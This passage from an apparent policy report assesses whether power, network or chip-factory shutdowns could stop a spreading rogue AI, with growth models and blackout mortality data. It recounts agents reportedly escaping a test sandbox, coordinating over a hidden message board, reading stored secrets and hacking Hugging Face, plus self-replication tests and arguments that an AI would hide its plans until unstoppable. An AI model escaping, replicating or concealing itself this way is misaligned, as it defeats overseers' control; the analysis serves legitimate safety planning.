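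Progress elsewhere has been uneven. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an October 2026 article in a conservative magazine, reported that federal regulators had rejected a plan to give data centers more responsibility during power shortages. Three months earlier, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write its first mandatory standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026. NERC's draft rules would require the owners and operators of sites drawing at least 50 megawatts from high-voltage lines to register. Officials would then know whom to call at each large site, but not what software was running there.

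In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) suggests a shutdown that would not need an order. Mechanical breakers with no internet connection would be installed on the power inputs of data centers, internet providers and major network equipment. Once a week, they would all cut the power at the same time unless a person at each site had acted within the previous three hours to keep it on.

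If breakers cut a data center's power unless its operators renewed it every week, nobody would have to prove an emergency or agree on who was in charge before a shutdown. But operators who had renewed the power for years would probably keep doing so out of habit, and an AI that had falsified their monitoring would give them no reason to stop. A forgotten renewal would disconnect all of a provider's customers by accident. The breakers would also have to sit between the backup system and the computers, because cutting power on the grid side would only start the generators.

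### Where the compute is

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own more than half of the world's AI compute. In 2025 Epoch compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, in which companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power and about 75 percent was in the United States. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute and overrepresented large, publicly announced machines.

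Officials who wanted to stop most AI compute could start with a short list of companies. But those companies spread their chips over many sites and rent a large share of them to customers, whose software they do not normally inspect. The rest of the world's chips belong to smaller cloud companies, universities, governments and businesses that keep a few servers in an ordinary building. A targeted cut has to reach the particular machines running the AI, even if most chips are elsewhere.

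Running a model takes less compute than training it, which is why the smaller sites matter. To generate a fragment of text, a computer performs roughly two operations for each of the model's learned numbers, one multiplication and one addition. Training requires the same calculation for each fragment of the training text, then about twice that much computation to work out how to adjust the numbers, for a total of roughly six operations per learned number per fragment.

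Suppose a developer trained a model with 1 trillion learned numbers on 15 trillion fragments of text. Training took about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and generating one fragment takes about 2 × 10¹², so the training run took as much calculation as generating 45 trillion fragments. A single copy writing 50 fragments a second, faster than most people read, would need more than 28,000 years to generate that many.

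Memory is the tighter limit when running a model. At one byte for each learned number, this model would take up one terabyte, which fits in a server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as about eight American homes, which is far too little to appear in a register of large electricity users. Ignoring cooling, a site at the 75-megawatt threshold in Texas could power 7,500 of these servers, and one at NERC's 50-megawatt threshold could power 5,000.

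An AI running on one server at a small site can do only so much work at once. If its plan required thousands of copies working around the clock, it would need a large data center or many stolen machines, and either would be easier to notice. Thickstun, who thinks an AI would need enormous compute to take over the internet, was describing an operation of that size. A targeted cut could end the large operation but still leave a few copies running slowly.

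If the world had 20 million AI chips and officials could not find 1 percent of them, those 200,000 chips could run 25,000 copies of the model above. The AI would have to gain control of them first, but the example shows why cutting off 99 percent of compute would shrink an AI's activity but might not eliminate it.

### Disabling chip factories

Closing the factories that make AI chips would be a scorched-earth tactic, meant to deny a rogue AI more computing power. The idea comes from planning for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2021 McKinney and Harris proposed in *Parameters*, a US Army War College journal, that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories so that China would gain less by invading. Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, said in 2022 that there was no need to blow them up, because they could not keep producing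 without foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML.

Only ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company had assured Dutch officials it could disable those machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Disabling the machines would do less permanent damage than blowing up buildings, and it would not require soldiers to reach the factory. Foreign suppliers would also have to stop sending parts, materials and technicians.

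Closing chip factories would take far too long to slow a rogue AI in an emergency, because existing chips would keep working. If 5 percent of AI chips failed each year, 95 percent would still work a year after every factory closed. If the total would otherwise have doubled in that year, the remaining chips would be a little under half the number the world would have had. The closure would stop the number of chips from growing, but it would hardly affect a copy of the AI that needed only eight.

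Halting chip production could matter more in a long struggle. An AI that was gradually acquiring computers would find fewer to acquire, and companies would have less compute for training more capable models. But officials would need the cooperation of South Korea and the United States, where Samsung and Intel also use ASML's most advanced machines. They would also need China's cooperation, since its leading chipmaker, SMIC, produces somewhat less advanced chips with older equipment.

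Closing chip factories would hurt people long before it slowed the AI. New phones, laptops and servers would run short within months, and the machines defenders used to search for the AI would wear out along with everyone else's. A smaller shortage in 2021, mostly of older types of chip, cost the world's carmakers about $210 billion in revenue, according to the consulting firm AlixPartners. In 1812 the Russians burned grain that the French needed that week, but closing chip factories would cut off only future supply, and the AI could keep using the chips it already had.

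### When a targeted cut works

Disconnecting a data center from the grid is an awkward last resort. Officials would do it when the operator would not or could not shut the machines down, but then probably nobody at the site would turn off the backup generators either. If the operator does cooperate, there is little need to cut grid power, because staff can open the breakers between the backup system and the servers. This stops the AI's machines at once and leaves the rest of the building running.

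Staff would first disconnect the machines from every network, so that the AI could not send out its weights or a warning before the power was cut. They would then save the logs and disks if they could do it quickly, because investigators would need them to look for other copies of the AI. Cutting the power last would avoid much of the damage to evidence described in *The Law of Stop*. Staff would also have to check whether the data center's software was set to restart the lost work at another site, as many cloud services do automatically after a failure.

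If the operator refuses, officials need a court order and people on site to enforce it. Cutting grid power can still help in two situations. At a training site without backup power for its chips, it would work immediately. At a site with generators, it would force the site to start using up its fuel, which may help police who have already surrounded the building and disconnected its cables. If the cables were still connected, an AI on backup power would have hours or days to escape through them.

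Each additional site running a copy of the AI makes it harder to stop them all. If officials had a 90 percent chance of stopping the AI at any one site before it reacts, and the sites were independent, they would have about a 35 percent chance of stopping it at all ten sites. Sites in other countries would also require cooperation from governments that might refuse. A partial success could still remove most of the AI's compute and force it to start again from a smaller base, which would help a great deal if defenders used the time to find the remaining copies.

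The Brown scenario is close to the best case because the AI runs as one copy on rented machines at a known address. To get cooperation, though, someone would first have to persuade the firm or the building's owner that the AI's logs are false. Shutting down those machines would not cancel the logins the AI had created at a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. Those organizations would have to find and revoke the logins, but their electricity and networks would still be working.

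## Whether a shutdown could outpace a spreading AI

The longer an AI has to copy itself elsewhere, the harder it is to stop by disconnecting it at one address. Responders need time to learn about the AI (detection lag), choose a response (decision time), and carry it out (execution time). Meanwhile, the AI may be multiplying. Its doubling time is how many hours or days the number of copies takes to double.

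Suppose people take four days to notice a spreading AI, two to decide on a shutdown and one to carry it out. In those seven days, the number of copies grows 128-fold if it doubles daily, but only 1.6-fold if it doubles every ten days. Speeding up a step that is already short gains little. Egypt's internet providers withdrew most of their routes in 20 minutes, and doing it in ten would make little difference against an AI that had gone unnoticed for a month.

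### How quickly copies grow back

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Copies of an AI double every *d* days, and a shutdown leaves a fraction *f* of them running. After *t* days, the number of copies is *f* × 2^(*t*/*d*) times what it was before the shutdown. The AI is back to its old number when this equals 1, which happens after

*t* = *d* × log₂(1/*f*) days.

If the shutdown leaves 1 percent of the AI's copies, the AI needs log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings to return to its earlier number. At one doubling a day, that takes about 6.6 days. If the shutdown also lengthens the doubling time to ten days, recovery takes about 66 days.

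| Copies left running | Days to recover, doubling every day | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 10 | 33 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 20 | 66 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 30 | 100 |

If copies double daily, a shutdown that leaves 0.1 percent of them instead of 1 percent delays the AI's return to its old number by about three more days. Leaving 1 percent but slowing growth tenfold, so that copies double every ten days, delays it by about 60 more. Even if only one copy in a million survived, daily doubling would restore the old number in 20 days. The AI cannot grow back if no copies survive, and officials have a realistic chance of achieving that when it is in one or two known places.

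Slower growth also makes cleanup feasible. If copies double every day, defenders have to remove half of them each day to hold the number steady. If copies double every ten days, removing about 7 percent a day is enough. But the defenders would have to do this under the same shutdown.

The growth stays slow only while the shutdown lasts. If officials reconnect everything after two weeks, the surviving 1 percent will have grown to 2.6 percent of the AI's original number, and daily doubling will bring back the rest in another five days. The AI then recovers about 19 days after the cut instead of 6.6. People go without the network for 14 days, and each of those days delays the recovery by nine tenths of a day.

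Real outbreaks also slow down as they run out of machines to infect. If an AI already occupied every computer it could break into, further delay would gain it few copies, so officials could spend longer planning. The number of copies is a poor measure of danger, since one copy with the login to a water utility's controls could do more harm than a thousand idle ones.

### How fast an AI could spread today

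The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tracks how well AI models perform tasks required to copy themselves across the internet without help, such as passing an identity check at a financial service or buying computing time. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

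The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If an AI had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. But an AI can try again, so a low success rate may only slow it down unless its failures alert someone. The institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

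Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that in 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, instructed several models to copy themselves to another computer in a test network, and some succeeded. The researchers had deliberately put security flaws in that network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to soft jelly and said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be easy to notice. An expert cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made the same objection, and thought a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate because it needs so many resources.

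Anthropic researchers then tested whether a much smaller model could spread. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps on cheap household devices but made mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. They estimate that the number of copies would double in a matter of days and that such an AI would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off".

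In one simplified test, researchers put an AI worm on one of eight connected computers. GLM-5.2, a larger openly published model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had started the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are strong objections to any claim that such a worm could spread now. They are weaker objections to the forecast, which extrapolates from how quickly small models have been improving, though that improvement could slow down.

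The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that an AI worm on weak hardware could take days to complete parts of the replication process, and that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centers. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found two studies from 2025 with conflicting findings. Neither showed an AI replicating for long without human help while it had to find resources and avoid detection.

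For now, less capable models would spread more easily than the most capable ones. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion learned numbers, which confines them to data centers, where their developers can more easily watch them and shut them down. A model with 26 billion learned numbers would take up about 13 gigabytes at half a byte per number. Sending it would take 17 minutes at 100 megabits per second and 29 hours at 1 megabit per second.

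If weak hardware already limits the AI to one doubling every three days, a slower network might lengthen that to only four or five days. The regrowth example assumed that a shutdown could slow doubling tenfold.

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary malware has already spread much faster than Zhou and Freeman expect an AI to spread. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, which hijacked cameras and home routers, initially doubled about every 75 minutes and infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. An AI could also release ordinary malware and direct it from a few computers without copying itself to each infected machine. In that case, cutting the AI off from the machines it controlled might help more than slowing its replication.

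### How long people took to notice in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much time people can lose before they consider a shutdown. OpenAI's agents ran in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that agents had got online by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents moving through the network with the help of an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

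On 4 July the agents caused an outage by overloading the internal system that held the message board. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had used, but four days later the agents found another way to communicate, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face dates the attack on its own systems to 9 to 13 July, and the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports more than 17,600 hacking actions. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours.

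Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, asked whether the attack had affected it. On 19 July OpenAI connected the agents' tests with intrusions into its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realized only then that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

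OpenAI took 11 days from the start of the attack to learn that its agents were behind it, and the company whose systems they had entered noticed the attack first. Agents had first reached the internet 55 days before OpenAI made the connection. For most of that time, some employees knew that agents were getting around the controls, so the delay was partly the result of decisions. OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to their attempts to solve the tests and has acknowledged that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

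If those agents had been copying themselves and doubling every three days, they would have multiplied about 13-fold in 11 days and, if they had found enough machines, more than 300,000-fold in 55 days. This is only an illustration, since the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could stop them. But they were not trying to evade their developer over the long term, as a rogue AI might. Sabin reports that they also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including login details for sensors in its own monitoring tool.

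The earliest of the three intrusions by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for about three months, from April until the company reviewed its old tests.

### Worms that spread faster than the response

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the early internet. It kept reinfecting the same machines until many became unusable. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of those connected, began as a rough guess.

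Programmers at Berkeley worked overnight and sent out fixes the next morning. Many sites had disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, so the fixes could not reach them. A few hours after the worm's release, a friend of Morris had anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, but the network was so disrupted that they arrived too late to help. Most sites removed the worm within days.

A shutdown could cut computers off from a fix. In May 2017, a researcher registered a web address that the WannaCry malware checked before doing any damage, and any copy that could reach the address then stopped. Copies on machines without internet access kept going. A national internet shutdown then would have protected some computers from infection but let the malware damage others that the web address would have protected. Officials who had shut down a network to slow an AI might have to distribute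 fixes by radio or by couriers carrying storage drives.

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm spread too fast for anyone to decide on a shutdown in time. The number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers, at least 75,000 machines. It had no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic clogged networks, put cash machines out of service and delayed flights. Administrators spent the following hours blocking its messages. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, and computers that had it were safe.

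The Slammer worm was about 400 bytes long. A 13-gigabyte model is more than 30 million times larger, so it could not spread nearly as fast. If the number of copies took days to double, people would have time to decide whether to shut networks down, provided they had noticed the AI. If an AI did spread within minutes, only an automatic shutdown could stop it, and officials would have to accept that such a shutdown would sometimes disconnect people by mistake.

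### Organizations that disconnected themselves

Several large organizations have cut off their own systems during a cyberattack. Their experience is the closest guide to how long such a shutdown takes when people must decide during an attack.

NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world on 27 June 2017 and reached the shipping company Maersk. Employees ran through the headquarters in Copenhagen telling people to unplug their computers, but technicians took more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network, and by then the malware had wrecked most of it. Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The only surviving copy of the database that controlled access to its network was in Ghana, where a power failure had disconnected the computer before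 the attack.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, acted much faster. Attackers entered its office network on 29 April 2021 using an old account. Detection took eight days, until an employee found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May. The company then took about an hour to order a shutdown, and staff needed about 15 minutes to close 5,500 miles of pipeline.

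Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. Colonial had shut it down as a precaution, and the shutdown caused most of the public harm. Drivers rushed to buy gasoline, and thousands of filling stations ran out. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, much of which the US government later recovered, and restarted the pipeline after five days.

Ireland's health service had an even longer warning. An employee opened an infected file on 18 March 2021, and antivirus software flagged suspicious programs on that computer two weeks later, but was set only to record them. On 14 May the attackers encrypted files across the service. Managers then switched off every system in the country's public hospitals and clinics and cut the national health network's outside connections. By then, eight weeks after the intrusion, the attackers had encrypted about 80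 percent of the systems, though the shutdown may have saved the rest. The attackers gave up the decryption key within a week, but staff took until September to restore nearly everything. By late 2022 the attack had cost the health service more than €80 million, not counting harm to patients.

Jaguar Land Rover detected an attack on 31 August 2025 and shut down its systems worldwide within about two days, but the attackers had already taken some data. The company did not begin restarting its factories until 8 October, and suppliers that depended on its orders laid off workers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the loss to the British economy at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organizations.

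In three of these cases the attackers revealed themselves, with a ransom note or by making computers unusable. A rogue AI trying to keep running would have no reason to reveal itself. The organizations also needed days or months to restore what they had shut down in minutes or hours, even though they could hire outside experts, order new equipment and use other people's networks. After a national shutdown, every organization would be competing for the same experts at once, and backup power would keep some of the AI's machines running in the meantime.

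### An AI that escapes before anyone notices

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would never start the shutdown. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, first notes that companies earn money from their data centers and are reluctant to switch them off. In tests, developers have already seen AI models plan to steal their own weights, and have explained the incidents away as incompetence or as a product of the test.

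An AI smarter than people would have a strong reason to hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. Its developer might not notice when it became capable enough to escape, since people are bad at computer security. By the time someone did notice, it could have code running elsewhere on the internet, be operating from a data center in a hostile country, or be running smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. In that case the AI would control how long detection took, and deciding faster or rehearsing the shutdown better would not help.

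The role-playing exercise in Washington seems to support this argument. Its organizers based it on *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might overtake people within a few years. The players lost even after unplugging AI servers around the world. By the end of the shutdown, they had also switched off every AI that might have helped them find the one in hiding.

But the players did not act out the AI's return to power. They agreed in discussion afterward that a superhuman AI would probably trick people, hack its way out or find some method they had not thought of. No shutdown, however fast, can succeed against an opponent that is assumed to always find a way.

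Weaker systems make mistakes that people can notice. OpenAI's agents crashed the system they were using to communicate, and the small models in Anthropic's tests failed to put the steps together. A large model would also have to move a conspicuous amount of data. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and propose six warning levels, from normal operation to a fundamental failure of control. If they are right, people will probably catch some less capable systems first, and could use those cases to practice finding copies and cutting them off.

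Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that people also have to act on what they catch. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in May and let the test continue in June, much as the supplement would predict. The known cases are only those somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often an AI has gone undetected. A developer could test its detection by having people hide a harmless program in its systems and timing how long the security team takes to find it.

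Even an AI that escaped unnoticed would usually have to make many copies of itself before it could do the most damage. One copy becomes a million after about 20 doublings, which would take 60 days at one doubling every three days. Ordinary searches might find it in that time, without any shutdown. But an AI that could cause a catastrophe from a few computers would not need to spread, so slowing its replication would not protect anyone.

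## What long blackouts do to people

Cutting the power to stop an AI would also cut it to everyone else on the same part of the grid. In *What happens during a blackout* (2011), Petermann, Bradke and colleagues advised the German parliament on what would follow if several federal states lost electricity for at least two weeks. They traced how phones, transport, water, food, medicine, money and prisons would each fail, and how one failure would cause others. They thought a collapse of society as a whole would be almost impossible to prevent. Germany has never had such a blackout, so this is a forecast, but parts of it can be checked against shorter or smaller blackouts elsewhere.

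### The first day

Landline phones and home internet stop at once because the equipment in the house needs power. Mobile phones still have charge, but a surge of calls overloads the masts within minutes, and the masts' batteries soon run down. Electric trains stop, some of them in tunnels. Traffic lights go out, and jams and collisions block the streets that ambulances need. In the blackout of August 2003 in the northeastern United States, rescuers freed people from elevators 800 times, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*. In New York City, the pumps that lift drinking water in buildings of more than six floors stopped working, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

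Card readers and cash machines fail too, so people can buy only what they have cash for. Gas stations cannot pump fuel from their underground tanks, and Petermann and colleagues expect car traffic to fall sharply after 24 hours as drivers run out. Ambulances, fire engines and backup generators need the same fuel.

Some services hold up better. Large airports can handle a few flights, banks can keep settling payments among themselves, and radio stations can reach anyone with a battery-powered radio. But a bank's working computers are little use to a customer who cannot contact the bank or withdraw money.

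### The first week

Waterworks need electricity to draw water from the ground, treat it and pump it uphill. As the storage tanks empty, low-lying districts may still get some water by gravity, but higher ones get none. Toilets stop flushing, and sewage thickens, blocks pipes and escapes where the pumps have no backup power. People cook and light their homes with open flames, which makes fires more likely just as firefighters lose water. Germany has 5,200 emergency wells, but people would have to walk to them or wait for deliveries.

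Most pharmacies and doctors' offices close on the first day. Care homes and dialysis centers then start sending their patients to hospitals, which are running on generators and trying to discharge people. Dialysis patients usually need three sessions a week, and each session uses more than 100 liters of purified water. Insulin and blood products run short. Petermann and colleagues expect that by the end of the week many people would be dead or seriously ill, and that local and regional help could no longer keep medical care going.

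Puerto Rico had many of these problems after Hurricane Maria destroyed its grid in September 2017. A month later, only 9 of its 68 hospitals had grid power, and dialysis centers seem to have lacked generator fuel, clean water and working phones, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* reports that people at home could not run medical equipment or keep medicines cold.

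Food also runs out within days. Factories stop, frozen stock thaws, and shops sell what they have left. Pigs and poultry kept in sheds by the thousand need ventilation, and if the generator fails, many die within hours. Governments hold emergency grain, but someone has to mill it, cook it and distribute it to people who may have no way to hear where to collect it.

### Later weeks and public order

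Germany has large stocks of fuel, and workers can fill tanker trucks from many of the tanks by gravity. Petermann and colleagues think the fuel would be hard to distribute, because officials could not find out which waterworks or hospitals were about to run out. Food and cash would be hard to distribute for the same reason. Money matters more as the weeks pass, since people who cannot pay for food may become frightened or angry even where food is available. As staff failed to arrive, prisons would have to keep inmates locked in their cells and might need to move them elsewhere after a few days.

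Petermann and colleagues expected violence from some people and generosity from others, and doubted the common assumption that the public would panic. Researchers had little evidence about how people behave in a blackout lasting weeks. Puerto Rico's long blackout is a poor guide because aid kept coming from the mainland. If many regions lost power at once, fewer places could send help.

More recent German blackouts have been much smaller. On 3 January 2026 arsonists attacked a cable bridge in Berlin, cutting power to nearly 50,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses. Full supply returned on the fifth day, according to lawmakers quoted in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stärkung der kritischen Energieinfrastruktur* (2026). BAKS (2026), Germany's federal academy for security policy, blamed such long repairs on a lack of spare lines. People in Berlin could walk or drive to a district with lights,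 shops and working phones, which they could not do if the whole region lost power.

Two German civil protection specialists, Geier and Lauwe, wrote in the journal APuZ (2024) that a long and widespread blackout in Germany was unlikely, despite growing risks from disasters, cyberattacks and war. Their assessment would not apply if a government chose to cause one.

### How researchers count the deaths

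Death certificates seldom mention a power cut. If a woman has a fatal heart attack on the fourteenth floor and the ambulance crew has to climb the stairs, her certificate will probably list heart disease. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number of people who died minus the number they would have expected to die without the blackout. They calculate the expected number for each day from earlier years' records, allowing for temperature, the day of the week and long-term trends.

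*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,630 deaths in Spain over the three days beginning with the blackout of 28 April 2025, 147 more than its model predicted. Because daily deaths vary by chance, the range for the excess ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Of 162 comparable days, most of them in other years, 11 had a larger three-day excess. The method can show that more people died than usual, but it can't show that the blackout caused those deaths.

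### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 p.m. and affected more than 50 million people for about ten hours. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight deaths came from fires, fumes or similar accidents as people improvised light, heat or power.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of these. In Portugal the estimate was 6, and the range included zero. To get these estimates, they trained three statistical models on deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024, tested them on early 2025, excluding the week of the blackout, and used the one that predicted best.

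This agrees well with the earlier Spanish estimate, but both teams counted much the same deaths, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths in Spain. Some very frail people may have died only a few days early, or including four more ordinary days may have hidden a real increase. The weather was mild, so of the four cases, this one best shows the effect of an outage alone. Spain's main business association put the cost at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1 percent of the country's annual output.

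### New York, 2003

The power failed in New York City at about 4:10 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a day with temperatures above 90°F. Some neighborhoods had power again by early the next morning, but it did not return to the whole city until that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

*Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the number expected from the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and the day of the week. Deaths from accidents rose by 122 percent and other deaths by 25 percent, about 90 extra deaths in all. If the blackout had only brought deaths forward by a few days, fewer people than usual would have died afterward, but the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August.

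Heat probably contributed, since people lost their air conditioning. Adjusting for outdoor temperature does not remove this effect, because on an ordinary day that hot, many people would have been in cooled rooms. Researchers disagree about how much heat mattered, and the study that reported the elevator rescues treats it as minor because the blackout began late in the day.

### Texas, 2021

The Texas blackout is the closest of the four to a self-inflicted shutdown, because operators cut the power on purpose to save the rest of the grid. Early on 15 February 2021, during a severe freeze, power plants and gas wells were failing as demand for heating rose. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect customers, eventually cutting as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand. At the worst point, about 4.5 million homes and businesses had no electricity.

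Texas utilities meant to rotate the outages so that nobody would be without power for long. But they had to spare the lines serving hospitals and other critical sites, which used so much of the remaining supply that the utilities could not rotate outages among the rest. Some households went without heat for up to four days. Utilities also cut power to gas facilities whose owners had not registered them as critical, which reduced the gas supply to power plants. Officials planning a shutdown for an AI would need an accurate list of such dependencies, which Texas lacked.

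The state health department eventually attributed 246 deaths to the storm and its effects, about two thirds of them to cold. BuzzFeed News, using the excess-death method, estimated 702, with a range of 426 to 978. Some of those people would have died in the freeze even with the power on. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion, including damage from burst pipes and other effects of the cold.

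### Puerto Rico, 2017 and 2018

Between Hurricane Maria and the end of 2017, households in Puerto Rico went an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage, according to NLIHC's *Deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria Far Higher than Official Count*. Officials first counted 64 deaths, based on the causes doctors wrote on death certificates. The government later accepted an estimate of 2,975.

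The estimates differ partly because so many people left. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 16,860 deaths from mid-September 2016 through March 2017 and 18,510 on the same dates a year later, 1,650 more. Their figures imply that the population meanwhile fell from about 3.37 million to 3.26 million. At the earlier death rate, the smaller population would have had about 16,330 deaths, so the excess rises to about 2,180.

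Estimates of excess deaths rise when they account for people leaving, because a smaller population would normally have fewer deaths. In *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018) estimated about 1,200 excess deaths using census trends and about 3,000 after accounting for people who fled after the storm. They preferred the higher figure, which Puerto Rico's government adopted. That figure still excluded evacuees who died on the mainland, according to the University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria*.

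Other researchers estimated 1,139 deaths, according to the University of Maryland's *Tracking Maria's Toll*. A survey of 3,299 households led to an estimate of 4,645, with a wide range of 793 to 8,498 because the survey found only 38 deaths.

Cowan and colleagues found that the risk of dying from heart disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) rose after the hurricane, with the risk from sepsis up 43 percent. Such deaths are expected when clinics close and clean water is scarce, but floods, blocked roads and ruined houses also kept people from care. In GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying*, the researchers behind the estimate of 2,975 deaths said that more work was needed to find out how the hurricane had contributed to each one.

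### What the weather added

| Blackout | Time without power | Estimated excess deaths | Per million residents | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 | 3 | Mild |
| New York City, 2003 | Up to 29 hours | 90 | 11 | Hot |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to 4 days | 702 | 24 | Severe freeze |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 84 days on average | 2,975 | 900 | Hurricane |

Deaths per person rise with the length of the blackout, but the longer blackouts also came with more severe weather, and four cases are too few to separate the two effects. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* comes closer to separating them by comparing Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 with homes that went through the same storm and kept it. Mortality among residents of the homes that lost power was about 25 percent higher in the week after landfall and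 about 10 percent higher over 30 days. Those homes may also have suffered more damage, though adjusting for the residents' characteristics changed the result little.

A shutdown would be safer in spring or autumn than during a freeze or a heat wave, but officials might not have time to wait for mild weather if the AI were spreading. A shutdown lasting months would extend into summer or winter anyway.

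### A whole country without electricity

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which hackers damage 50 generators in the northeastern United States. The attack cuts power to 93 million people in fifteen states and Washington, D.C. Some areas recover within a day, while others wait for weeks. The report estimates the loss to the American economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. It predicts that deaths would rise but does not estimate by how many.

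The Lloyd's scenario leaves most of the country working and able to send help. David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, has asked what would happen if electricity and industry failed everywhere and did not come back. Farmers would lose factory-made fertilizer and pesticides, tractor fuel, and power for irrigation pumps.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, by Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues, estimates how much the world's maize, rice, wheat and soybean yields would fall without industrial inputs. It uses a statistical model of how yields around the world vary with these inputs. In the first year, while people rationed the remaining stocks, yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent depending on the crop. Once the stocks were gone, they would fall by 35 to 48 percent. Parts of Europe and the Americas would lose up to 75 percent,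 while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

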